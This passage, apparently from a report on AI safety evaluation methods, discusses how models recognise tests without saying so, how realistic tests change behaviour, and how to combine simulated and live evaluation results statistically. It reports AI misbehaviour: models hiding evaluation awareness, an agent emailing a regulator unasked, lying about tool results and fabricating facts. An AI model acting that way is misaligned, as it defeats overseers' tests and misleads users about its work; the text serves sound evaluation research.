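The share of logs in which a model says it suspects a test is a lower bound on how often it does, and can be far below the true rate. If a model suspects a test in 40% of runs but mentions it in only one in 20 of those, evaluators will find such remarks in 2% of the logs. They would find the same 2% if the model suspected a test in 2% of runs and always mentioned it, so they cannot distinguish the two cases from the remarks alone. Evaluators may also have no access to the model's reasoning, where many such remarks appear. Souly and colleagues recorded no suspicion from GPT-5, but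 they could not read its reasoning.

Some researchers look for awareness in a model's internal activations instead. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe for each of six open-weight models from the average difference between its activations on prompts that said a real user was speaking and on prompts that said an AI evaluator was. They then used the probe to score other prompts. At the best layer of each model, a randomly chosen benchmark question received a more test-like score than a randomly chosen message from a real user more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to a set of benchmark questions showed no sign of suspicion of being tested. The probe failed to predict which replies would show it. The correlation was below 0.19 for every model, and for four of the six it was weaker than the strongest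 correlation found with a random direction.

These results are consistent with models recognising tests without mentioning it. They could also mean that the probe partly detects something else, such as differences in subject and style between benchmark questions and real messages. When Heidari and colleagues pushed models' activations in the probe's test-like direction, the models talked more about being tested, which is better evidence that the probe has something to do with awareness.

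Testing a detector on a model whose evaluation awareness is known can show how much the detector misses. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes how to build such a model. The model puts a meaningless marker in its reply whenever it believes it is being evaluated, but never mentions the evaluation in words. A judge that looks for remarks expressing suspicion of a test should find none, while the marker shows when the model was aware. A detector that works on this model could still fail on one that came to hide its awareness without special training.

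A model's awareness of being tested distorts the test only if it changes what the model does. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it. It cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how the model responded to harmful requests, so recognition affected behaviour in at least those models.

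### Realism and fidelity

Looking real can improve a test's fidelity, but it is not enough if the changes that make the test convincing also remove the precondition.

More realistic tests of GPT-5.5 seem to have left out the conditions under which much of its worrying behaviour occurred. In the standard Petri tests, much of that behaviour consisted of drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. GPT-5.5 took these steps when it had found documented wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down, and could not reach a human. The more realistic tests never produced this combination, and the model's score for worrying behaviour fell. The lower score is no evidence about what GPT-5.5 would do if the combination arose in deployment. An automated score for how closely the tests kept to their original purpose also dropped, from 0.88 to 0.73. Ahlqvist and colleagues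 traced the problem to the copy of GPT-5.5 that criticised the drafts. It mentioned the test's specific aim in only about 9% of its criticisms, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8.

For the other three models, the more realistic tests produced more worrying behaviour. Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse when a test made the harm explicit, but went along with harm embedded in routine work. Passing the less realistic tests would have made this model look safer than it was.

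A test may also be indistinguishable from ordinary use and still lack a rare circumstance that the dangerous behaviour depends on. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it. A test that leaves the model unsure may resemble most of deployment but miss the few occasions when the model has that confidence.

Tests don't always need to be realistic. A model that breaks into a practice server has shown the skill to do so, whether or not it recognised the exercise. Suspecting a test may also make little difference to honest mistakes, such as deleting the wrong files after misreading an instruction. Some real tasks also look like tests. Souly and colleagues argue that if the same tasks occur in both settings, the model should be about as suspicious in deployment as in the test, so its test behaviour is still representative.

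Testers can check whether realism matters for a particular hazard by running the same scenario at several levels of realism while holding the precondition fixed. If the hazard rate changes, the less realistic versions are poor evidence. A steady rate is encouraging, though it would also occur if the model recognised every version as a test.

The company can roughly estimate how much suspicion lowers the simulated rate. Suppose its agent never takes a damaging action when it suspects a test, and otherwise behaves as it would on a real network, where the rate is θ. If a is the share of simulated runs in which the agent suspects a test, the simulated rate will be (1 − a)θ. Suspicion alone would reduce 5% to 0.5% only if a were 90%. If the agent suspected a test in only half of the runs, the expected simulated rate would be 2.5%, and the company would need another explanation for the rest of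 the gap.

### Comparing the test with real behaviour

Part of that gap could be chance. If the simulated and live suites had the same underlying rate, there would be only about a 4% chance of at least two of the four damaging actions occurring in the 40 live runs. The simulation therefore probably understates the hazard, but a rough 95% interval for the ratio of the live rate to the simulated rate runs from 1.4 to about 70. That range is too wide to determine how much the company should discount the simulated runs, which is a question for the methods that combine suites of unequal fidelity.

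With more data, the company could compare the two rates separately for each kind of scenario, since an average can hide serious failures. Suppose two simulators are each tried on 100 kinds of scenario. Simulator A's hazard rate is wrong by 5 percentage points for every kind. Simulator B's is wrong by 1 point for 95 kinds and by 81 points for the other five. Both have an average error of 5 points, but relying on B for those five kinds would be dangerous.

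A quantile curve shows this difference by plotting, for each percentage of scenarios, the error that this percentage does not exceed. A's curve is flat at 5 points, while B's stays at 1 until 95% and then jumps to 81. The average error over the worst 5% of scenarios, called the conditional value at risk, is 5 points for A and 81 for B.

In practice, nobody knows the real rates exactly. Lin, Wang and Iyengar (2025), in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, deal with this by calculating a confidence interval for the real value in each scenario, then taking the largest error consistent with it. Some intervals will miss the true value, so the curve needs a correction. If the intervals are right a fraction γ of the time on average, and there are many scenarios, the error that a fraction τ of scenarios do not exceed is at most the height of the curve at

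γτ + (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.87, for example, a bound that covers 90% of scenarios comes from reading the curve at 91.3%.

Lin and colleagues applied this to four language models that simulated people's answers to 235 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. They compared 200 simulated answers per question with up to 500 human ones. All four models did better than random answers on more than 80% of the questions, but each was far from the human answers on some questions. GPT-4o's errors were the most even across questions, while Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 had much larger errors on their worst questions.

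Even with 235 questions, the formally guaranteed coverage is about 10.5 percentage points below the stated coverage, so the guarantee does not extend to roughly the worst tenth of questions. The guarantee also assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of those the simulator will face, so the curve cannot show errors on kinds of scenario that nobody sampled.

For rare hazards, the main obstacle is a lack of real data. The method needs more than one real outcome per scenario, because with a single yes-or-no outcome in each, a hazard that happens half the time in every scenario would look the same as one that always happens in half of the scenarios and never in the rest. In the survey data, the bounds were very loose with 50 human answers per question and much tighter with 500 or more. The company has only 40 live runs in total. It could still draw such a curve for more common behaviour,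 such as how often the agent probes the network or asks for permission, and treat a bad tail there as a warning about the hazard.

The choice of error measure also matters. Lin and colleagues used the squared difference in their survey example, which treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Their method allows other measures, including max(0, real rate − simulated rate), which counts only cases where the simulation makes the agent look safer than it is.

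Past use can supply a larger reference sample, and deployment simulation can also break the error down by source.

### Written tests and laboratory work

Sometimes a test and the real activity differ so much that only a separate experiment can compare them. Most tests of whether AI could help a novice make a biological weapon rely on written questions, and models have outperformed experts on several of these. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such models help novices with physical work.

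A randomised trial compared 77 people who used AI models and the internet with 76 who used the internet without AI. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were off. The participants had little or no laboratory experience and worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main outcome was whether they completed three tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

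Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). High scores on written questions did not lead to a clear advantage in laboratory work.

The trial's records suggest some reasons. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to request the right ones. Some skills may also be easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task that enough participants completed to allow this analysis.

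The models may still have been useful. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so if 6.6% of people succeed without AI, anywhere from about 1.6% to 17% could succeed with it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had little power. By their calculation, it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Its sensitivity to a doubling was therefore low, and a null result should not change anyone's estimate much.

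Other results favour the AI group. It succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The team also tracked 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. Using a statistical model that pooled the tasks, the team estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. Still, a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

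The trial also simplified the real activity. The laboratory was already equipped, and participants did not have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one continuous project. But the novices had only four hours of training in using AI, and the models date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues caution against using the results to estimate the worst case. A forecast for newer models, or for people with some laboratory training, would need a separate trial, which would have to be much larger if success remained this rare.

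## Combining evaluations that differ in fidelity

Pooling the results of the company's three suites into one estimate gives four damaging actions in 3,440 runs, or about 0.12%, but this rate doesn't estimate anything the company needs. If the live suite's 5% is right, 0.12% is about 40 times too low for θ, mostly because 2,997 of the runs could not have contained a hazard. It is also more than twice the risk per deployment task, πθ, which would be 0.05%, because the testers created the precondition far more often than it will occur in deployment. Doubling the sandbox suite could nearly halve the pooled rate without making the agent any safer.

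Leaving out the 2,997 irrelevant runs gives 4 in 443, or 0.9%. But 400 of those 443 runs used the imitation network, so this figure largely reflects the simulated suite's rate of 0.5%. Averaging the three suites' rates gives 1.8%, but this gives the sandbox suite's three relevant runs as much weight as the simulated suite's 400. Importance weights can't correct for a difference in the agent's behaviour, so they don't help here.

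### What a total hides

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, uses "projectibility" for whether a result justifies a particular conclusion about unobserved cases. Reynolds argues that a published total can discard the information needed to draw that conclusion.

In an invented example, evaluators score a system on 100 tasks, change the test conditions and score it again. The average score stays the same. Every task's score may have stayed the same too, or 50 tasks may have improved by 0.2 while the other 50 got worse by 0.2. It may also be that no score changed, but ten tasks had an expected loss of 0.8 both times. A reader who sees only that the average change was zero can't tell a stable system from an erratic one, or from one that reliably fails at the same ten tasks.

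The second pattern occurs in practice. Reynolds cites a dataset of 32 comparisons in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. A model's average score changed by a median of 0.7 percentage points, while scores on individual questions changed by a median of 6.8 points.

The hazard rate could also vary between scenarios in the simulated suite, which produced two hazards in 400 runs. Suppose the suite consists of 20 scenarios with 20 runs each. If both hazards occurred in the same scenario, the observed rate was 10% in that scenario and zero in the others. A company whose real tasks mostly resemble that scenario should expect a θ much closer to 10% than to the overall rate of 0.5%.

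Reynolds also warns against combining two sound results without checking that they are compatible. Suppose a benchmark score predicts how many defects a legal-research system leaves in its drafts, and lawyers catch 90% of defects across all the systems. Multiplying the predicted number of defects by the 10% that lawyers miss can give a misleading estimate of how many remain after review. If the highest-scoring systems mostly omit relevant cases, which lawyers seldom notice, and the others mostly invent citations, which lawyers easily catch, the estimate will be too low for the highest-scoring systems. The company would make the same mistake if it multiplied the rate of attempts in simulation by the damage per attempt on replica servers when the agent makes different kinds of attempt in the two settings.

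Direct evidence from the target setting can sometimes replace a weaker chain of evidence. The company has 43 runs with the real precondition, which would be enough if they gave a precise estimate, but they contain only two hazards. The company therefore has a reason to use the simulated runs too, if it can decide how much weight to give them.

### The power prior: counting each run as a fraction of a run

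Medical statisticians face this problem when they have a small new trial and a large old one. Ibrahim and Chen proposed the power prior for it in 2000. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, review this method and its successors. Applied to the company's data, it is

p(θ | all runs) ∝ L(θ | real runs) × L(θ | simulated runs)^δ × p₀(θ)

Here p₀(θ) describes what the company believed about θ before the tests, L is the likelihood (the probability of the observed results at each possible value of θ), and δ is the discount factor. The simulated runs have no effect if δ is 0 and count as much as real ones if δ is 1. If there are several imperfect suites, each can have its own discount factor. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) describes a variant that also links the factors, so that evidence about one informs the others.

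For yes-or-no outcomes, the calculation is simple addition. A Beta(α, β) distribution has a mean of α/(α + β). Each hazard adds 1 to α and each clean run adds 1 to β, but a discounted run adds δ instead of 1. Starting from the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), the 43 real runs give Beta(2.5, 41.5), with a mean of 2.5/44, or 5.7%. This is higher than the observed 2/43 because the prior counts as half a hazard in one run. With δ = 0.25, the simulated suite adds half a hazard and 99.5 clean runs, giving Beta(3, 141), with a mean of 2.1%.

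The company expects ten deployment tasks with the precondition. The chance of at least one damaging action in those ten, averaged over all the values θ might have, is

1 − ∏ (β + i)/(α + β + i), with i running from 0 to 9

| Discount factor | Simulated runs counted | Mean θ | Chance of at least one damaging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.7% | 41% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 4.1% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 40 | 3.2% | 27% |
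| 0.25 | 100 | 2.1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 1.4% | 13% |
| 1 | 400 | 1.0% | 10% |

The choice of discount factor changes the estimate of θ by a factor of four. The choice matters most near zero, where counting the equivalent of 40 simulated runs lowers θ more than counting the other 360. The estimate also looks more certain as it moves away from the live result. When the simulated runs get full weight, the 95% interval for θ runs from 0.3% to 2.1%, which excludes the 5% the company saw on the real network.

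The power prior assumes that every suite measures the same θ and that the weaker suites need only be given less weight. If the imitation network lowers the rate, discounting its runs reduces their influence but doesn't correct the bias, and a large enough suite will still dominate the estimate. Suppose the company ran the simulation 40,000 times and again saw hazards in 0.5% of runs. At a factor of 0.25, the estimate of θ would be 0.52%, and the live suite would have almost no effect on it.

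The factor should therefore shrink as a biased suite grows. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for this. For a single rate it is

δ = 1/(2ND + 1)

where N is the number of simulated runs and D measures how far apart the two settings are. If q is the simulated rate, then

D = q ln(q/θ) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − θ)]

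When the rates are identical, D is zero and the simulated runs should get full weight. When they differ, the number of runs worth counting cannot exceed 1/(2D), however large the suite. With q = 0.5% and θ = 5%, D is 0.035 and the limit is about 14 runs. For the company's 400 runs, the best factor would be 0.035, which gives a mean θ of 4.4% and a 34% chance of at least one damaging action.

The formula requires θ, which the company is trying to estimate, so it is more useful for showing what a proposed factor implies than for choosing one. A factor of 0.25 is best if the real rate is about 1.4%, so someone who proposes 0.25 should be willing to defend the view that the simulation understates the hazard about threefold. Reznik's "best" factor gives the best predictions on average, but a company that fears underestimates more than overestimates might want a lower one.

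Reznik finds that discounting a whole suite works better than keeping a small part of it at full weight. If the company kept 14 simulated runs at random, there would be a 93% chance that it would miss both hazards.

### Bias adjustment: shifting and widening a result

If the company thinks the simulation understates the hazard, it can correct for that directly. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, give a method for doing so. Let y be a study's estimate, with sampling variance s². Experts judge the study's likely bias, m, and the variance of their uncertainty about it, v. The study then enters the analysis with

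estimate y − m, and variance s² + v

Subtracting m shifts a study's result, and adding v to its variance widens the uncertainty. Each study's weight in the average is one divided by its new variance. The full method also adds extra variance to every study to account for differences that the experts failed to explain.

Turner and colleagues separate two sources of bias by imagining a perfect version of each study. Internal bias is the difference between the actual study and its perfect version, and external bias is the difference between the perfect version and the question of interest. In the simulated suite, a scoring fault would cause internal bias, while the imitation network would cause external bias because it would still be an imitation even if the testers ran the suite perfectly.

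They tried the method on eight studies, only one of them randomised, of an injection that stops some pregnant women from developing antibodies that could harm a later baby. The four researchers assessed the studies themselves, using a checklist of possible biases. For each bias, they marked a range they thought twice as likely as not to contain the true value. Before adjustment for bias, the injection appeared to multiply the odds of developing the antibodies by 0.28, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.46. After adjustment, the figure was 0.25, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.56. The injection still looked effective, but the evidence was now equivalent to about 35 observed cases instead of about 90.

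The company can conveniently work with the logarithm of the rate, where adding a bias multiplies the rate itself. The sampling variance of the logarithm is roughly one divided by the number of hazards. Suppose engineers who have not seen the results judge that the simulation probably understates θ by a factor of three, and that the true factor is twice as likely to lie between one and nine as outside that range. Their judgement raises the simulated rate from 0.5% to 1.5% and reduces its weight in the average to 22%. Combining this adjusted rate with the 43 real runs gives a θ of 3.6%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 12%.

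A larger simulation would not dominate this estimate. With 40,000 simulated runs and the same hazard rate, θ would be 3.4%, because more runs reduce s² but leave v unchanged.

The method depends on the experts being right about both the direction and the size of the bias. Turner and colleagues insist that assessors should not base their judgements on the observed results, because those results would then influence the answer twice. An engineer who knows that the live rate was ten times the simulated one can't give an independent opinion. The arithmetic is also rough when there are only two hazards in each group, and it can't be done for a suite with none, because zero has no logarithm. In that case, the company should include the bias in a full probability model instead.

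### Letting the results decide how much to borrow

Hierarchical models estimate how much suites differ instead of taking it from experts. Each suite k has its own rate θₖ, and all the rates come from a common distribution:

log-odds of θₖ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

The model estimates the centre μ and the spread τ from the data. If the suites give similar results, τ is small and the model pulls their rates strongly towards one another. If the results differ widely, the model leaves each rate close to that suite's own result.

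*A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* (Villner and Bottai, 2025) points out that researchers usually have too few types of study to estimate the spread well, so their starting assumptions strongly influence the result. The problem is extreme for the company, which has only two groups of runs. A rough version of the calculation gives a θ of 1.6% if τ is 0, 3.3% if τ is 1 and 4.1% if τ is 2. Two groups are too few to estimate τ reliably, so the company would have to choose a value for τ instead of for δ.

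The model also assumes that the suites are exchangeable, meaning that there is no prior reason to expect a higher rate from one than from another. This is false for the company if it expects suspicion to reduce damaging actions in simulation. The centre μ may not be worth knowing either, because the company wants the rate on a real network, not the average over real and imitation ones. Villner and Bottai give the example of a model combining studies of people with studies of animals, whose overall average applies to neither.

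The company can also estimate the discount factor, δ. The normalised power prior starts with a distribution for δ and updates it along with θ. If the company initially treats every value of δ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the mean of δ falls only from 0.5 to about 0.4, and the estimate of θ is about 2.2%. The mean changes so little because 43 runs are weak evidence about δ. The chance of exactly two hazards in those runs is 12% if δ is 0.035, 6% if it is 0.25 and 3% if it is 1.

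More data would be of limited help. Pawel, Aust and Held show in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) that the estimated factor never converges to 1, even with unlimited data from two sources that agree perfectly. Shen (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proves a similar result for a wide class of models, and also that the factor falls to zero if the sources differ at all. Reznik argues that falling to zero is correct, because a tiny fraction of an enormous suite can still amount to a useful number of runs, but that failing to reach 1 wastes good data.

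A mixture prior is simpler. It assigns some probability to the simulation being fully reliable and the rest to its being irrelevant, then updates both. If the company starts at 50% each, the real runs lower the probability that the simulation is reliable only to 49%, because the result was about equally probable in both cases. Two hazards in 43 runs would be unlikely if the simulation were reliable, but if it were irrelevant, θ would be so uncertain that no particular result would be likely. The combined estimate of θ is 3.4%.

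Developers may also want to use test results from an earlier model. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, studied the equivalent problem for safety-critical software. Suppose engineers are certain that a new system is at least as reliable as the old one. They prove that treating the new system as if it were the old one, then updating on its test results, can give an estimate that is too optimistic, even though this approach seems cautious.

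An invented example shows why. An old agent is equally likely to have a hazard rate of 0 or 10%. Its replacement has a rate of 0 in the first case and 1% in the second, so it is never worse. The replacement then completes 50 clean runs. Engineers who assume it has the old agent's possible rates will nearly rule out 10%, since an agent with that rate would have only a 0.5% chance of a clean result, and their average estimate will be 0.05%. But the improvement made the remaining hazard harder to detect, because an agent with a 1% rate would complete 50 clean runs 61% of the time. The correct estimate is 0.38%, about seven times higher.

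### Choosing the factor

The company has too few live runs to determine the discount factor, so it needs other evidence. The best source would be earlier agents that it tested both in simulation and on a real network. Suppose it has five, and their real rates were 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9 times their simulated rates, with a typical ratio of 4.2. A bias adjustment based on these ratios and their spread gives a θ of about 3.5%, close to the estimate based on the engineers' judgement. The ratios are a good guide only if the new agent resembles the old ones. An agent that is better at recognising simulations may have a much higher ratio than any of the five.

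The fidelity checks described earlier can also inform the choice, but their scores are not discount factors. If a model judges a test more realistic than a real transcript in 26% of comparisons, the company should not use a factor of 0.26 for that test on that basis. Some checks instead support correcting the measured rate. If the agent suspects a test in half of the simulated runs and never causes damage in those runs, the company should double the simulated rate from 0.5% to 1%. Giving each run half the weight would leave the rate unchanged.

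Without such data, the factor has to come from expert judgement. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* acknowledges that even in medicine it can be hard to get a good value from experts. Some researchers assign weights by type of study. Villner and Bottai describe a scheme by Spiegelhalter and Best that gives randomised trials a weight of 1, studies based on patient registries 0.5 and series of individual cases 0.2. These weights are easy to apply, but a careful registry study and a careless one would get the same weight.

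AI evaluators have no accepted table of this kind. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) states that AI evaluation research lacks common standards for producing comparable evidence. Its five principles concern what a study can support and do not specify how many real runs a simulated run should count as. Reynolds opposes any single score for how well a result carries over, because the same result may support one conclusion well and another badly. An evaluator who uses 0.25 therefore has to justify that number for the hazard in question.

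Reporting the answer for a range of factors is more honest than reporting it for only one. *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials* reports a range for a children's trial with too few patients. (It calls a factor of 0.5 a "50% discount", so a factor of 0.25 would be a 75% discount.) For the company, the chance of a damaging action ranges from 41% to 10%. Reporting only the 18% in the middle would hide how much the answer depends on the uncertain choice of factor.

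A range is also easier to use if it comes with the point at which the decision changes. Suppose the company will deploy the agent only if the chance of a damaging action is below 20%, which happens when the factor is above about 0.21. The managers then need to agree only on whether each simulated run is worth more than about a fifth of a real one, rather than on an exact factor.

The company should also check how often its method would lead to a bad decision, as medical regulators expect of anyone who borrows data. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), covers borrowing from earlier trials. According to Ji's *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), companies should justify their starting assumptions, state what will count as success, and work out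 in advance how their design would perform.

This check gives a worrying result for the 20% rule. Suppose the agent causes damage in 5% of tasks on a real network and 0.5% in simulation, so the true chance of damage in ten real tasks is 40%. If the company repeated all its tests many times, it would wrongly approve the agent 11% of the time using only the real runs, and 60% of the time if it also counted the simulated runs with a weight of 0.25.

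Borrowing from the simulated runs helps if the simulation is accurate. If the true rate is 0.5% in both settings, the company would reject an acceptable agent 19% of the time using the real runs alone, but less than 1% of the time if it added the simulated runs. The company therefore has to weigh the risk of delaying a safe agent against the risk of releasing a dangerous one, and it should do so before it sees the results.

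### A success in a poor imitation may deserve full weight

A discount factor reduces the weight of hazards and clean runs equally, but poor fidelity often affects them differently. Missing tools, an early time limit or a model's suspicion that it is being tested can all prevent a hazard that would otherwise have happened, but they are much less likely to make an incapable model succeed.

In the earlier example of a weak suite, a success raised the probability of a dangerous capability from 30% to 90%. The suite seldom gives false alarms, so a success is 20 times as likely if the model has the capability. Someone who applied a factor of 0.25 because the suite is crude would raise 20 to the power of 0.25, get 2.1, and conclude that the probability is only 48%. This would penalise the suite twice for its low sensitivity, which the calculation already includes, and would discount the success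 for false alarms, which are rare. If the logs confirm that the model broke into the practice server, the estimator should count that success in full.

The same reasoning applies to rates when the fault can only hide hazards. Suppose a different agent caused damage in 40 of 400 simulated runs and in none of 40 live ones. If the simulation could only suppress the behaviour, θ would be about 10% or more, and the chance of 40 clean live runs would be at most about 1.5%. A power prior would give an estimate between the two results. It would be better to find out what went wrong, because either the live suite lacked part of the precondition or the simulation produced hazards of its own.

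Simulations sometimes produce such hazards. A replica server may lack the defences of a real one, or the scenario may push the agent towards damage more strongly than any real task would. An agent that knows the target is fake may also attack it because nobody will be hurt. A success on an undefended replica still shows that the agent can attack an undefended server, but it is weak evidence about defended ones. Turner and colleagues similarly criticise weighting studies by quality scores, because the scores ignore the direction of the bias. Before choosing a discount, the estimator should ask whether each known fault would create hazards, hide them, or could do either.

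### Gaps that several tests share

Combining suites can go wrong if they share a fault. Suppose three tests each have a sensitivity of 0.6 and all find nothing. If they are independent, the chance that all three would miss an existing capability is 0.4³, or about 6%, but a shared fault would make that chance higher.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that all three tests lack the same precondition, such as a tool the model needs, so that none can detect the capability. If each test still has an overall sensitivity of 0.6, its sensitivity when the precondition is present must be 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. The chance that all three miss the capability is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.14³, or about 30%.

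| Clean tests | Chance of missing the capability if independent | With a 30% chance of a shared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 6% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 30% |

If a model has a 30% chance of having the capability before testing, three independent clean tests reduce that chance to 2.7%. With the possible shared gap, they reduce it only to 11.5%, compared with 14.6% after a single clean test. The second and third tests therefore add very little, and seven more like them would add almost nothing. Adding one test that is certain to include the missing precondition, also with a sensitivity of 0.6, would reduce the chance that every test misses an existing capability from 30% to 12%.

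The estimate gets worse if testers measured the sensitivity of 0.6 on reference models in an environment where the precondition was present, because the sensitivity then doesn't include the risk of a gap. The chance that all three tests miss the capability becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4³, or 34%.

Tests that look different can share the same gap. For example, three organisations may use the same simulator, AI judge or published tasks. Reynolds points out that three tests built from the same source materials do not support a conclusion independently of one another, and that 20 outputs from one version of a model are not evidence about 20 systems. The 32 comparisons in Reynolds's own example are not independent either, because they share questions and involve related models.

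An estimator cannot work out the probability of a shared gap from the test results, because a safe model and a shared gap would both produce clean results. But the estimator can look for likely gaps by tabulating which suites include each part of the precondition. In the company's case, only the live suite includes both parts by design. If all 40 of its tasks and the three relevant sandbox runs were short, none of the company's real runs would reveal a hazard that appears only after hours of work. Changing the discount factor would not reveal it either, so the next live run should be long.

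## Replaying past usage and checking the forecast after release

Most of the tests described so far measure θ by creating the precondition, then rely on a separate estimate of π. A developer with an earlier model in use can often estimate the product of the two directly. The developer takes real conversations with the old model, has the new model write the next reply, and counts how often the hazard occurs. Vague requests, frustrated users and failing tools turn up about as often as they do in ordinary use, including in combinations that testers would not have thought to list. The hazard's rate in these replies therefore estimates P(H) without importance weights.

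OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared the method's forecasts with how three OpenAI models behaved after release. The method has five steps.

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message (the "prefix") and deletes the rest.
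2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the one real users have.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the instructions for the AI grader that detects each kind, and measures how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. If the developer releases the model, it runs the same graders on real conversations. It then checks whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the predicted rates were.

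Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't reveal the graders' mistakes. If a grader misses half of all cases both times, the forecast can match the measured rate while both are half the true rate. The graders for misaligned behaviour also read the model's written reasoning, and that reasoning may become less informative. According to Transformer, a publication that covers AI, Tomek Korbak, a core contributor to the study, is "deeply worried" about this trend. OpenAI reports in GPT-6 Astra's system card that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

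### The forecasts and what they had to beat

The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

The team compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The previous-rate baseline assumes that each behaviour will be as common with the new model as with the last one. The challenging-prompts baseline uses real prompts that had made OpenAI's models misbehave. In the system card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI warns that error rates on such prompts do not represent average use. The team therefore fitted a curve for each category to convert scores on the prompts into real-world rates. They had data from only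 three earlier models to fit each curve, and the prompts covered only nine categories, all of them disallowed content.

Nine categories over three releases give 27 predictions of whether a behaviour would become more or less common. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six failures were ties, because no model gave an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine out of ten and the challenging prompts in seven out of ten. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the challenging prompts nine times, so neither did much better than chance.

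The simulation also predicted actual rates. Across 60 combinations of category and release, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

These figures are less impressive than they look, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates, with a median error of about 1.5 for both.

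The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Mentioning that it may be under test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
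| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, which the previous-rate baseline could not have done. But its forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, was 21 times too low. Five of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error when deciding whether to release a model.

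The simulation did not beat the previous-rate baseline overall. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about 66% of the time (p = 0.66).

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where it mattered, with a smaller error than the previous-rate baseline in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It had the smaller error in only three of the other nine. However, nobody knows before release which categories will change. Selecting the categories that changed also disadvantages the baseline, which always predicts no change.

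### How the scoring rule affects the verdict

For the formal comparison, the team used the binomial negative log-likelihood. If the forecast is p and the behaviour occurs in K of N replies, the loss per reply is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

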